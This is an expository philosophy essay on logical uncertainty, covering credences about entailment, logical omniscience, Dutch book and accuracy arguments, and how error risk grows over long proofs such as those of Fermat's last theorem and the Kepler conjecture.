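# Uncertainty about logical entailment, and what trust in an authority on complex proofs does to it

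## What it is to doubt that one claim follows from another

One claim entails another when it is logically impossible for the first to be true and the second false. "97 is a prime, and every prime above 2 is odd" entails "97 is odd", and anyone who understands the sentences can see that it does. Other entailments are much harder to see. A person can believe a set of claims, understand a further claim, and have no idea whether it follows from them. This is called logical uncertainty, which Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, define as "probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of beliefs". Unlike uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, it can be resolved by more reasoning, without further observation of the world. The question is how someone in this state should think, and how much they should change their beliefs when a mathematician or a machine that has done the reasoning tells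 them the result.

Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat noted it in the margin of a book around 1637 and left no proof. A student in 1990 who accepted ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of their subject, could understand the theorem and still wonder whether the axioms entailed it. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof in 1993, but it contained an error, and he completed the proof with the help of a former student, Richard Taylor. It was published in 1995. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) reports that this proof ran to some 129 pages, relied on many earlier results and took months to verify. Some of those earlier results rest on assumptions stronger than ZFC, but *Andrew Wiles’ Proof of Fermat’s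 Last Theorem, As Expected, Does Not Require a Large Cardinal Axiom* (2023) credits the philosopher Colin McLarty with showing that a fragment of ZFC can replace them. The axioms therefore already entailed the theorem in 1990, when the student was unsure whether they did.

### Entailment and proof

Logicians define entailment precisely in two ways, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* (2005). On the first definition, A entails B if there is no counterexample, meaning no interpretation of their non-logical words that makes A true and B false. On the second, A entails B if there is a proof, meaning a finite series of small steps, each permitted by a fixed rule, that starts from A and ends at B. In first-order logic, which mathematicians usually use to state ZFC, the two definitions are equivalent because a proof exists exactly when no counterexample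 does.

"Logically impossible" is a stricter standard than "impossible". If water is necessarily H₂O, then nothing could be water without being H₂O, yet "this is water" does not entail "this is H₂O" in the logician's sense. Chemists needed experiments to discover that connection, whereas people can discover what entails what without them.

Confidence that a claim is entailed is separate from confidence in a particular proof of it, though people often report one as if it were the other. A proof can exist before anyone has written it down, and a text that looks like a proof may not be one. The 1993 manuscript was faulty, even though the theorem it was meant to prove did follow from the axioms. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had said publicly that he was 99.9% sure the proof of Fermat's last theorem was all right. He repeated the figure in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog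 post about the first complete version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The remaining 0.1% covers the possibility of a gap in the literature, which would not by itself have made the theorem false or meant that it did not follow from the axioms.

### Credences and the rules for them

Buzzard's 99.9% is a credence, an agent's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1 (here, 0.999). Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains why dividing attitudes into belief, disbelief and neither is too coarse. Two sailors both believe that there will be no storm, but they differ in how strongly they believe it. One is virtually certain and takes the boat out, while the other thinks a calm sea only slightly more likely than not and stays ashore. Edgington grants that real degrees of belief are seldom as precise as a decimal, but defends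 the numbers as a useful idealization.

Probability theory supplies the rules for how credences should fit together. Andrey Kolmogorov gave the axioms their classic form in 1933, for sets of possibilities. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states them for claims, with P(A) for the credence in A:

- **Logicality.** If A is a logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", P(A) = 1.
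- **Non-negativity.** P(A) is never below 0.
- **Additivity.** If A and B logically exclude each other, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Credences that obey all three axioms are coherent. The axioms refer to which claims are logical truths and which logically exclude each other, whether or not the agent has noticed, so a coherent agent is certain of every entailment, however hard it is to find.

One more notion is needed, the conditional probability of B given A. It is the share of the credence in A that falls on cases where B is true as well:

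P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is not 0.

If 70% of the balls in a bag are red and 60% of the red ones have a black spot, then 42% of the balls are red and spotted, and dividing 0.42 by 0.70 returns 0.60. According to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, two people do the corresponding thing in thought when they argue over whether q will happen if p does. They add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis.

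### Doubting the premises, the conclusion or the step

Someone who doubts an argument may doubt its premises, its conclusion, or the step between them. These doubts are easy to confuse, partly because people say "I'm not sure that follows" to express any of them.

In a story of Edgington's, only the premises are in doubt. A notice announces that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. John meets Bright hurrying the other way, hears that Bright has an appointment elsewhere, infers that Dullard is lecturing, and goes to the pub. The notice might be wrong, and Bright might be lying, but John has no doubt that the conclusion follows. The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the credence in it. Ernest Adams showed in the 1960s that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties, so if John is 99% sure of each premise, he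 should be at least 98% sure of the conclusion. This limit stops being useful when there are a great many premises. For any given ticket in a million-ticket lottery, one can be nearly certain that it will lose, yet it is practically certain that they will not *all* lose. Edgington states the problem for an argument "which you recognize to be valid", and the limit on John's uncertainty depends on his recognizing that his argument is valid.

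In mathematics, for example, someone can be suspicious of the axiom of choice and still be entirely sure that Zorn's lemma follows from it. Mathematicians have proved that the two are equivalent, given the other axioms of set theory.

A person can also accept both the premises and the conclusion of an argument and doubt only whether the conclusion follows. Peano arithmetic is a set of axioms for the whole numbers, far weaker than ZFC. Hardly any mathematician doubts those axioms or Fermat's last theorem, but whether the axioms entail the theorem is less certain. McLarty (2010), in *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat’s Last Theorem?*, described the answers to questions of this sort as "not entirely known" and thought it probable that Peano arithmetic suffices. The logician Harvey Friedman had conjectured that an even weaker system would do, though nobody had an independent strategy for showing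 it. In a discussion among Lean's users, preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Jason Rute reported that most logicians thought the theorem provable in Peano arithmetic, and added that they might never get around to proving it.

If the 1990 student is sure of the axioms but doubts the theorem, they must also doubt that the theorem follows from the axioms, since anyone sure of both the axioms and the step has to be sure of the theorem. The two doubts can differ in size. If the theorem were false, particular numbers would violate it, and the axioms are strong enough to confirm the arithmetic. But the theorem might be true and still not follow from the axioms, since ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove every truth about whole numbers. A student who took that possibility seriously might have a credence of 0.9 in the theorem and 0.8 in the entailment, with the 0.1 difference being their credence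 that the theorem is true but doesn't follow from the axioms.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

When someone says how confident they are that B follows from A, they may be reporting any of three numbers. The first is their credence that A entails B. The second is their credence in "not A, or B", which logicians call the material conditional and which is false only when A is true and B is false. The third is P(B | A). These numbers can differ even in a simple case such as a lottery ticket.

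Let A be "this ticket wins", with a credence of one in a million, and let B be "it rains tomorrow", with a credence of 0.3. The draw has nothing to do with the weather, so the credence that the ticket wins *and* it does not rain tomorrow is 0.000001 × 0.7, or 0.0000007.

| Quantity | Value | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that A entails B | 0 | A winning ticket on a dry day is plainly possible |
| P(not A, or B) | 0.9999993 | The statement fails only if the ticket wins and the day is dry |
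| P(B given A) | 0.3 | Supposing that the ticket wins leaves the chance of rain as it was |

"Not A, or B" is almost certain here merely because the ticket will almost certainly lose. Put the two formulas next to each other and the source of the gap is visible:

P(not A, or B) = 1 − P(A and not B)

P(B | A) = 1 − P(A and not B) / P(A)

The second formula divides the same small quantity by P(A), so the less likely A is, the more the two results can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives a more ordinary example. A speaker is 90% certain that Sue won't be offered a job, and thinks it only 10% likely that Sue would decline an offer. The speaker's credence in "no offer, or Sue declines" is then 91%, but we wouldn't say the speaker is 91% confident that Sue will decline if the offer comes.

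The two numbers are equal when A is certain, and also when the agent gives zero credence to "A and not B". If A is certain, both equal P(B). The student is certain of the axioms and has credence 0.9 in the theorem, so "the axioms are false, or the theorem is true" and "the theorem, given the axioms" both get 0.9. But the student's credence that the axioms entail the theorem is 0.8.

A conditional probability of 1 does not amount to belief in an entailment either. A person who got soaked yesterday is certain that it rained yesterday, and remains certain on the supposition that the ticket wins. But the ticket's winning does not entail yesterday's rain, and the person knows this. Both P(not A, or B) and P(B | A) depend on how the agent's confidence is spread over the ways things might be, whereas the entailment claim concerns every logically possible case, including those the agent has ruled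 out. David Lewis proved in 1976 that, apart from trivial cases, no single proposition has a probability equal to P(B | A) under every way of assigning probabilities. The conditional probability is therefore not, in general, the probability that some claim is true, so it cannot be the probability of the entailment claim.

### An ordinary doubt with an odd object

Mathematicians have this kind of doubt all the time and act on it. They choose which conjectures to work on by how likely they think the conjectures are to be true, they reread their own proofs, and some of them bet. The blog Computational Complexity (2014) recounts a conversation in which Bill offers to bet Doug five dollars that the current proof of Fermat's last theorem does not depend on large cardinals, which are sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Doug declines, then finds McLarty's article the next day and learns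 that he would have won, because the proof as written does depend on them.

Such opinions can also be precise. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that a reasonable credence that some very large number N is prime, before anyone tries dividing it, is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that is roughly 1 in 230. These opinions also respond to evidence that falls short of proof. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield describes someone who has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. If the person had given a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong and still passing that test, the new credence is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%.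 The person has made no measurements and has only learned one more thing that the formula implies.

When someone is uncertain about a lottery, the ticket wins in some possible situations and loses in most, and the credence reflects how much weight each group gets. The doubt of the student of 1990 is odder, because there is no logically possible situation in which the axioms of ZFC are true and Fermat's last theorem is false. The digits of π are a simpler example. Yuan asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, and the natural response is to give each of the ten candidates a credence of about 1/10. But the digit isn't random, and nine of the ten candidates are as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5.

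Bloom and Demski turn this into a bet. A bettor has a credence of 0.5 that the digit is odd and 0.5 that it is even. One of these claims is logically impossible, and in standard logic an impossible claim entails everything, including that the bettor will receive a billion dollars. If the bettor is at least as confident of a consequence as of the claim that entails it, they should value the bet at 500 million dollars or more. Any sane person would instead give 0.5 to each parity and almost nothing to receiving the billion. But this is incoherent, because it means being less confident of a consequence than of the claim that entails it.

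## Why probability theory demands certainty about entailment, and whether rationality does

The bettor on the digit of π may be right to be incoherent. But the probability axioms rule out such doubts, for reasons that a few lines of algebra make clear.

### From the axioms to certainty

Suppose that A entails B. Then "A and not B" is true in no logically possible case, so its opposite, "not A, or B", is a logical truth, and Logicality gives it a credence of 1. The two claims exclude each other and between them cover every case, so by Additivity their credences sum to 1. That leaves nothing for "A and not B":

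P(A and not B) = 1 − P(not A, or B) = 0

Similar reasoning shows that a coherent agent gives logically equivalent claims the same credence. One can therefore split a claim into parts that exclude each other and add up the credences in the parts. Split A into the cases where B is also true and the cases where it isn't, and split B in the same way:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) = P(A and B)

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A)

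Since P(B and not A) is never negative, P(B) is at least P(A and B), which equals P(A). And if P(A) is not 0, dividing P(A and B) by P(A) gives

P(B | A) = 1

The student of 1990 was certain of the axioms of ZFC, so the only coherent credence for her to have in Fermat's last theorem was therefore 1, not 0.9. Working mathematicians have been in the same position. Dogramaci asks whether it was irrational to think the axiom of choice more likely than Zorn's lemma, or the reverse, before anyone had proved them equivalent. Whether or not it was irrational, it was incoherent for anyone certain of the other axioms of set theory. Coherence here requires what philosophers call logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical truth and at least as much confidence in a consequence as in whatever entails it.

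The student's credence of 0.8 in the entailment claim itself was incoherent too. In Kolmogorov's framework, a claim corresponds to the set of possible states in which it is true, and the credence in it is the weight of that set. "It will rain tomorrow" is true in some states and false in others, so its weight can be anything from 0 to 1. "The axioms entail the theorem" means that no possible state makes the axioms true and the theorem false. Whether that holds doesn't depend on which state is the actual one, so the entailment claim is either true in every state, with a weight of 1, or false in every state, with a weight of 0.

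The entailment claim still gets probability 0 or 1 under each of three ways of choosing the possible states, which Smithies (2015) compares in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*. If the states are the logical possibilities, the agent must be certain of all of logic. If they are the ways the world could really have been, the agent must also be certain that water is H₂O, and in fact of everything, since for any truth p it is necessary that p is *actually* the case. David Chalmers proposed using the states that ideal reasoning cannot rule out without observation, which requires certainty about arithmetic as well as logic.

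### Savage's bet on a digit of π

The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading developer of the theory of credences as a guide to choice, raised the problem in 1967. Someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question the same year and pointed out that the problem is entirely general.

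Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $100. To someone with a credence of 1/10 in each candidate, a guess is worth $10. Knowing the digit would make the prize certain, so computing it is worth up to $90. They should pay for the computation if it costs $50 and guess if it costs $95. But a coherent agent who knows how π is defined is already certain of the digit and gains nothing by computing it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concludes more generally that an ideally rational agent never needs reasoning to extend their knowledge, and that this is why the usual models of ideal rationality leave out reasoning.

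Talbott (2005), in a review of David Christensen's book *Putting Logic in its Place*, uses the example of the trillionth digit of pi, which is 2. Talbott learned this by googling it. Anyone else who wants to be confident of the answer must also rely on a source, or on software and hardware they have reason to trust. Even if someone could calculate the digit by hand over many years, the computer's result would deserve more confidence, because people often make mistakes. So a coherent agent is certain of the digit from the start, but a human being can reach that certainty only through empirical evidence about machines and other people.

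Savage's bettor therefore seems to be doing nothing wrong. Those who think rationality requires coherence argue from betting, accuracy and the nature of ideals.

### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated credences as prices. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in a claim regards 80 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and will buy or sell the bet at that price. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that together lose that person money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how a bookie can make a Dutch book against someone who violates the probability axioms.

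A bookie needs only one bet to exploit someone who violates Logicality. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.8 in a tautology, a claim that is true by its logical form, because they haven't recognised it as one. For 80 cents, they sell the bookie a bet that pays a dollar if the tautology is true. It is true whatever happens, so they pay out the dollar and lose 20 cents.

A bookie can use a similar trick on an agent who hasn't noticed that A entails B and has credences of 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B. The bookie sells the agent a one-dollar bet on A for 90 cents and buys a one-dollar bet on B from the agent for 70 cents.

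| Outcome | Agent's result on A | Agent's result on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | +$0.10 | −$0.30 | −$0.20 |
| A false, B true | −$0.90 | −$0.30 | −$1.20 |
| A and B both false | −$0.90 | +$0.70 | −$0.20 |
| A true, B false | +$0.10 | +$0.70 | +$0.80 |

The agent makes money only if A is true and B is false, which the entailment makes impossible. But the agent doesn't know about the entailment. If they spread their credence over all four outcomes, they must give at least 0.2 to the one where A is true and B is false, and the deal is fair according to their own credences.

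The bookie has to know that A entails B to plan the bets, and so has a logical advantage over the agent. In the usual version of the argument, the bookie knows nothing about the world that the agent doesn't, so only the agent's own credences are to blame for the loss. In *two puzzles on rationality of defeat*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant observed that to exploit someone's ignorance of the thousandth Mersenne prime (a prime that is one less than a power of two), you would have to know the number yourself. Another accepted that a person with a credence of 0.8 in an unrecognised tautology would lose to a better-informed opponent, but regarded this as an ordinary result of not knowing something.

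A defender of the argument can answer that the two kinds of ignorance differ. If you bet on last night's match against someone who has seen the score, you will lose, but you could have won if the score had been different. You could never have won a bet against the tautology, and you could have discovered this by thinking. That is true, but it only restates the difference between logic and fact. The argument was meant to settle whether it is irrational to fail to work something out when doing so would have taken a lifetime.

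Another participant in the forum discussion raised a more awkward objection to tolerating such doubts. If people may doubt entailments they haven't recognised, then someone with a credence of 2 in some claim can accept every premise of the betting argument but doubt that the conclusion follows. People could resist any argument for any rule of rationality in the same way. The participant who had dismissed the loss replied that people may no longer doubt an entailment once they know it is one. This seems right, but it means that an argument for a rule has force only for people who have followed the argument.

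Bets can also give a reason not to be certain. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, imagines proving a fairly complex theorem of logic and checking the proof several times. He would be extremely confident, but he shouldn't bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct, because he knows from balancing his checkbook that repeated checking can miss a mistake. If the house is worth $300,000, the bet is good only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in six million. A coherent agent would take the bet, because it is certain of the theorem.

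### The accuracy argument

A newer argument, developed by James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, replaces bets with a score for how far credences are from the truth. One common score is the square of the difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. In every logically possible world, a credence of 0.8 in a tautology scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, while a credence of 1 scores 0. The agent with 0.8 is therefore doing worse than they could, whatever the world is like.

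Dogramaci replies that an accurate attitude need not be rational. Someone who fully believed Fermat's last theorem without being aware of any proof would have had a true but irrational belief. People who object to a theory that requires belief in every logical truth already know that those beliefs would be accurate, so pointing this out doesn't answer their objection.

The argument for certainty about logical truths appeals to accuracy in every logically possible world. A lucky guess about the weather is accurate only in some of those worlds, while certainty about a logical truth is accurate in all of them. A defender could say that the agent therefore needs no evidence about which world is actual, but the agent does need to know which claims are the logical truths. Suppose the agent has not calculated a particular digit of π and gives each of the ten candidates a credence of 1/10. Their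 inaccuracy score, where lower is better, is 0.9² for the correct digit plus nine times 0.1² for the others, which comes to 0.90. Certainty about the correct digit scores 0, and certainty about a wrong one scores 2. Picking a digit at random and becoming certain of it therefore scores 1.80 on average, twice the score for spreading credence evenly. The agent can know that some other set of credences would be more accurate than theirs in every logically possible world, and still have no better option than to keep their own until they do the calculation.

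### Logical omniscience as an ideal

Many defenders of coherence concede that no human could achieve it, but say that an ideally rational person would. Richard Foley objected that if people can come closer to logical omniscience, they can also come closer to knowing every empirical fact, yet nobody thinks that ignorance of empirical facts is a failure of rationality.

Christensen answers in his book with a story about two hikers, which Smithies retells. Kelly knows that anyone near a grizzly bear cub is in danger and that she is near one, but she doesn't conclude that she is in danger. Cherry also knows about the danger of cubs but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither believes that Kelly is in danger, yet only Kelly seems irrational. Bad thinking often consists of lapses like Kelly's, and Christensen argues that a person who eliminated all of them would be logically omniscient. Eliminating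 them would not give anyone knowledge of every fact.

Dogramaci, who rejects the conclusion, describes an intuition that makes it look hard to avoid. Many people would agree that if you know p, and know that if p then q, you ought to accept q. Every consequence in first-order logic can be reached by a chain of steps about as simple as this one. So a person who took every such step would believe everything that followed from what they knew.

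Talbott thinks the argument from Kelly's lapse proves too much. Failing to collect evidence is sometimes irrational too, as Christensen grants, and someone who eliminated every such failure would have collected all the evidence there is. If we can learn nothing about human rationality from that limit, it isn't clear why we could learn about it from the logical one. Talbott adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem surprised most logicians of the early twentieth century, although they would have been quite confident of its premises, and that no reasonable conception of human rationality makes their surprise irrational.

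A weaker objection is that the ideal is out of reach. Christensen's book compares rationality with chess, where we can sensibly say that Garry Kasparov falls short of ideal play. Christensen later added two more examples of unreachable ideals, complete freedom from wishful thinking and perfect efficiency in a car. Smithies considers the principle that nobody ought to do what they cannot do, and replies that people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, may be unable to believe otherwise and are still irrational. We don't blame them for the belief, but a belief can be irrational without being blameworthy.

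Smithies also tries to explain why logic should differ from other subjects. In his view, beliefs about the world get their justification from experience, which can mislead, while beliefs about logic get theirs from the logical facts themselves. A demon who made the world look different from how it is could leave its victim perfectly rational. But if the demon made contradictions seem true, and the victim believed them for that reason, we would say that the demon had damaged the victim's rationality. Smithies concludes that everyone has justification for believing every logical truth, including those that nobody has ever proved. To hold a justified belief, however, a person must use that justification. If one person believes a theorem after proving it and another believes it as a blind guess, both have the same justification available, but only the first has used it.

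The demon's victim is confused about very elementary logic. The case supports the claim that a rational person cannot be wrong about too much of logic. The stronger claim, that a rational person cannot be wrong about or unsure of any of it, requires a further argument.

Christensen himself came to doubt that the ideal was a good one. He considers the possibility that a mistake in his reasoning has led him to believe a false theorem. This possibility entails that the theorem is false, so if he gives it any credence, he must give at least as much to the theorem's being false, and cannot be certain of the theorem. This argument uses the rule about consequences against the rule about logical truths. He could easily become certain of a theorem he had just proved, but that would make his beliefs less rational. Getting closer to coherence would therefore apparently make him worse, unlike getting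 closer to perfect efficiency, which makes a car better.

Smithies responds that Christensen should bet the house by the ideal standard but refuse by the ordinary standard, which allows for human limitations. Which he "ought" to do depends on whether we take those limitations into account. Smithies compares this with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just been humiliatingly defeated. Ideally the player would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit the opponent with his racquet, so he had better leave the court at once.

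Smithies also sees that approximating the ideal cannot simply mean having credences close to the ideal ones. If someone hands you 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all too complicated for you to tell apart, you should give each a credence of 0.5. Moving some of those credences towards 0 or 1 might bring you closer to the ideal, but you would be guessing. Smithies proposes that people approximate the ideal by reasoning better. That is more plausible, but it makes approximation depend on the quality of people's reasoning, and they no longer use the ideal credences as a guide.

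### What a perfectly rational person has to think about

Dogramaci suspects a confusion between two senses of "ideal." Physicists idealize when they ignore friction, and a philosopher can likewise ignore the limits of memory and time. This makes the theory easier to work with, but gives no reason to accept its absurd results as true. Christensen and Smithies instead use "ideal" for a person who follows every rule of rationality. Such a person would need unlimited memory and speed only if some rule of rationality required people to calculate faster or work through more proofs, and Dogramaci thinks none does. Someone who followed such a rule perfectly would be an ideal calculator, but people have no more obligation to be that than to be ideally fast and relentless counters of jellybeans in jars. Dogramaci admits having no argument for this view of rationality, and appeals to the reader's grasp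 of the concept.

He explains the hikers differently, using Gilbert Harman's rule that one should avoid cluttering one's mind. "Birds fly" entails that birds fly or the moon is made of cheese, but there is no reason to bother believing the latter. In Dogramaci's version of the rule, you have to believe a consequence of what you know only if you are interested in it, or ought to be, and only if it is a simple consequence or one that you have recognised. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and the conclusion is one easy step away. These reasons why her lapse is irrational don't apply to an obscure theorem. The argument from chains of simple steps also fails, because most of the intermediate steps are clutter.

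Dogramaci makes a related reply to Smithies. Even if everyone has justification for believing every logical truth, this only permits them to believe it, and people can leave most of their permissions unused without being irrational. Smithies takes sufficient justification for a belief to imply a requirement to hold it, and describes this step as a working assumption. Without that assumption, Smithies's account of where justification comes from could be correct and people would still be free to ignore most of logic.

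Dogramaci argues that the comparison with chess fails because a chess player has to move on every turn, while a thinker can decline to form any opinion. This works for someone who has never thought about Fermat's last theorem, but not for Savage's bettor, who has to stake money on a digit and so must choose, as a chess player must. Nor can the wish to avoid cluttering the mind with uninteresting beliefs explain why Andrew Wiles was free to doubt the theorem in 1990, since he was deeply interested in it. He was free to doubt it because it was neither a simple consequence of what he knew nor one he had recognised. Dogramaci leaves "simple" undefined, apart from suggesting a list of familiar rules such as modus ponens. He therefore has to explain why someone who cares about every step of a long proof, and finds each one simple, may still doubt its conclusion.

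Defenders of logical omniscience still have to explain how their ideal applies to a person who cannot tell what it requires. Talbott also points out that some philosophers and physicists have proposed replacing classical logic with another system. If they were rational to take their own proposals even slightly seriously, then it was rational to be less than certain of some classical logical truths.

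Dogramaci's own proposal ties the rules for credences to what a person is in a position to know, and it avoids that difficulty. It would require Savage's bettor to give the ten candidate digits credences that sum to 1, but it does not determine how much credence each digit gets.

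## How long and hard deductions create doubt

Dogramaci's account did not explain why a person can find every step of a long proof simple and still doubt its conclusion. Part of the reason is that each time they judge a step to be correct, they have a small chance of being wrong, so the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of steps.

### Small risks over many steps

Suppose that each step has the same chance e of containing a mistake, and that mistakes in different steps are independent. One step is then sound with probability 1 − e, two steps with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and all n steps of a proof with probability

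(1 − e)ⁿ

| Chance of a mistake per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, point out that if each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a proof with more than seven hundred steps probably contains a mistake. A reader who is 99.9% sure of each step should therefore still think that at least one is probably wrong.

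The assumption of independence matters. If every mistake came from a single misread definition that spoiled either all the steps or none, then 1,000 steps with a risk of 1 in 1,000 each would all be sound with probability 0.999, not 0.37. Real mistakes presumably fall between these extremes. When the risks are small enough, how the mistakes are related hardly matters, because the total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks, as with uncertain premises. For 1,000 steps with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each, the total is at most 1%.

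It is also unclear what counts as one step. Viteri and DeDeo found 142 linked claims in Wiles's 1995 paper on Fermat's last theorem, counting only the connections that Wiles states explicitly. They found 18,230 in a proof of Pythagoras's theorem written for Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The Coq proof has more because Coq needs much smaller steps, each of which is much less likely to go wrong. An error rate per step therefore means little unless we know how finely the proof is divided.

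The figures in the table are probabilities that a proof is sound, and the credence in its conclusion should usually be higher, because a flawed proof can have a true conclusion. Let s be the probability that the proof is sound, and t the credence that the conclusion follows from the premises even if the proof is flawed. The credence that the conclusion follows is then

s + (1 − s) × t

With s = 0.37 and t = 0.8, this comes to about 0.87. A reader can think that a proof probably contains a mistake and still be fairly confident that the theorem follows.

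René Descartes thought that long deductions were less certain than short ones because they depend on memory. In the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished around 1628, he wrote that we see a simple truth all at once, but know the end of a long deduction only as we know that the last link of a chain connects to the first, without having all the links in view. He recommended running through the deduction repeatedly, in one continuous movement of thought, until we hardly rely on memory and seem to see the whole at once. This may work for a page of geometry, but a reader on the last page of a 129-page proof has to rely on having been satisfied with the earlier pages. Repetition also doesn't correct a step that the reader misjudges in the same way every time.

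### Hume's regress of doubts

David Hume used the fallibility of reasoning to argue that reason, left to itself, would destroy all belief. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, 1.4.1), he grants that the rules of mathematics are infallible but points out that people make mistakes in applying them. Mathematicians grow more confident in a new proof each time they go over it, and more confident still when their friends approve of it. Hume takes this gradual growth as a sign that they had only probability all along. He also considers a long sum, which anyone can break down into additions of two small numbers. If each small addition were certain, the total would be too. Since the total is not certain, he concludes that the small additions are not certain either. He is reasoning from doubt about the whole to doubt about the parts, which is the reverse of the step-error model.

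Hume then argues that a person who has judged how likely a conclusion is should allow for the chance that this judgement is mistaken, then for the chance that the allowance is mistaken, and so on without end. He claims that each allowance weakens the belief and that no belief can survive infinitely many reductions.

Numbers show where this goes wrong. Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 in a conclusion, and you then reflect that the judgement behind that figure is only 95% trustworthy. If the judgement is worthless, you have no idea whether the conclusion is true, so your credence should be 0.5. Your overall credence is

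0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88

Repeating the correction with a fresh 5% doubt each time lowers the credence to 0.861, then 0.843, and eventually very close to 0.5. Hume might be content with that, even though it falls short of disbelief, because the original reasoning would have lost all its force. But the doubt need not stay at 5%. If it halves each time, to 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on, the credence never falls below 0.86, even after infinitely many corrections, because the reductions add up to a small total.

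A follower of Hume could ask why the doubts should shrink, given that the same fallible person makes every judgement. But doubting your own judgement need not lower your credence. If your credence is 0.9 and you think the right figure is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, it should stay at 0.9. It should fall only if you have reason to think you were overconfident, and after allowing for that once, you may have no reason to expect a second error in the same direction. Hume observed that nobody actually reasons their way out of all belief, and concluded that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought. Another explanation is that repeated doubts need not keep lowering credence.

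### How often published proofs are wrong

Hume was right that people make mistakes in demonstrations, but the evidence on how often they do is poor. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used AI models to review tens of thousands of mathematics papers and reported errors in 3.6% of those in geometric topology and 11.4% of those in dynamical systems. These figures are hard to rely on because Rivin gives no rate of false alarms and reports the total as over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another. Rivin also lists seven papers by Leonhard Euler as containing errors, but in four of these cases the AI system's own mathematics was also wrong.

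Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading journal into Lean. In seven papers, the theorem was false as printed because an assumption was missing. Most of these omissions were trivial. One theorem, for example, fails when a certain quantity equals 1, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. AI audits also found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, even though the team had already reviewed them carefully. By 2 October 2026, other groups had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the corrected statements. The team began with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean, so the 50 papers were not a random sample. The team also checked only the statements, not the proofs in the papers.

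Two other projects found faulty proofs. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes translating papers on economics and computation into Lean, reports several minor errors and some true theorems with incorrect proofs, but no fatal mistake so far. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports explicit counterexamples to a lemma in a published paper, which left a later result in that paper without a valid proof in the general case.

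This fits what mathematicians have long said about their own literature. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), incorrect proofs of correct statements are too abundant to catalogue, and Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, remarked that proofs are wrong "half the time". If a typical proof had 1,000 steps and half of all proofs contained a mistake, the error rate per step would be about 1 in 1,400, so even extremely careful authors could produce a literature like that.

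False theorems also get published. Waraskiewicz published one in 1937, Choquet generalised it in 1944, and Bing refuted it with a counterexample in 1948. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes mistakes by eminent mathematicians that nobody noticed for years, and one in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further errors. But these sources report many more faulty proofs than false theorems. If that holds generally, finding a gap in a published proof should lower one's confidence in the theorem only moderately.

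### Why a long proof can still convince

Mathematicians are usually far more confident in long proofs than the step-error model allows. Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, was an exception. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that after years of work, its referees were only "99% certain" of it. But even 99% is high confidence for a proof with so many steps that could be wrong.

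Viteri and DeDeo think the model fails because it treats a proof as a single chain. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 20 steps fails with probability 0.18. If two independent arguments of 10 steps each lead to the same conclusion, each fails with probability 0.096, but both fail with probability 0.009. Real proofs contain many such alternative routes because they use the same claims in many places.

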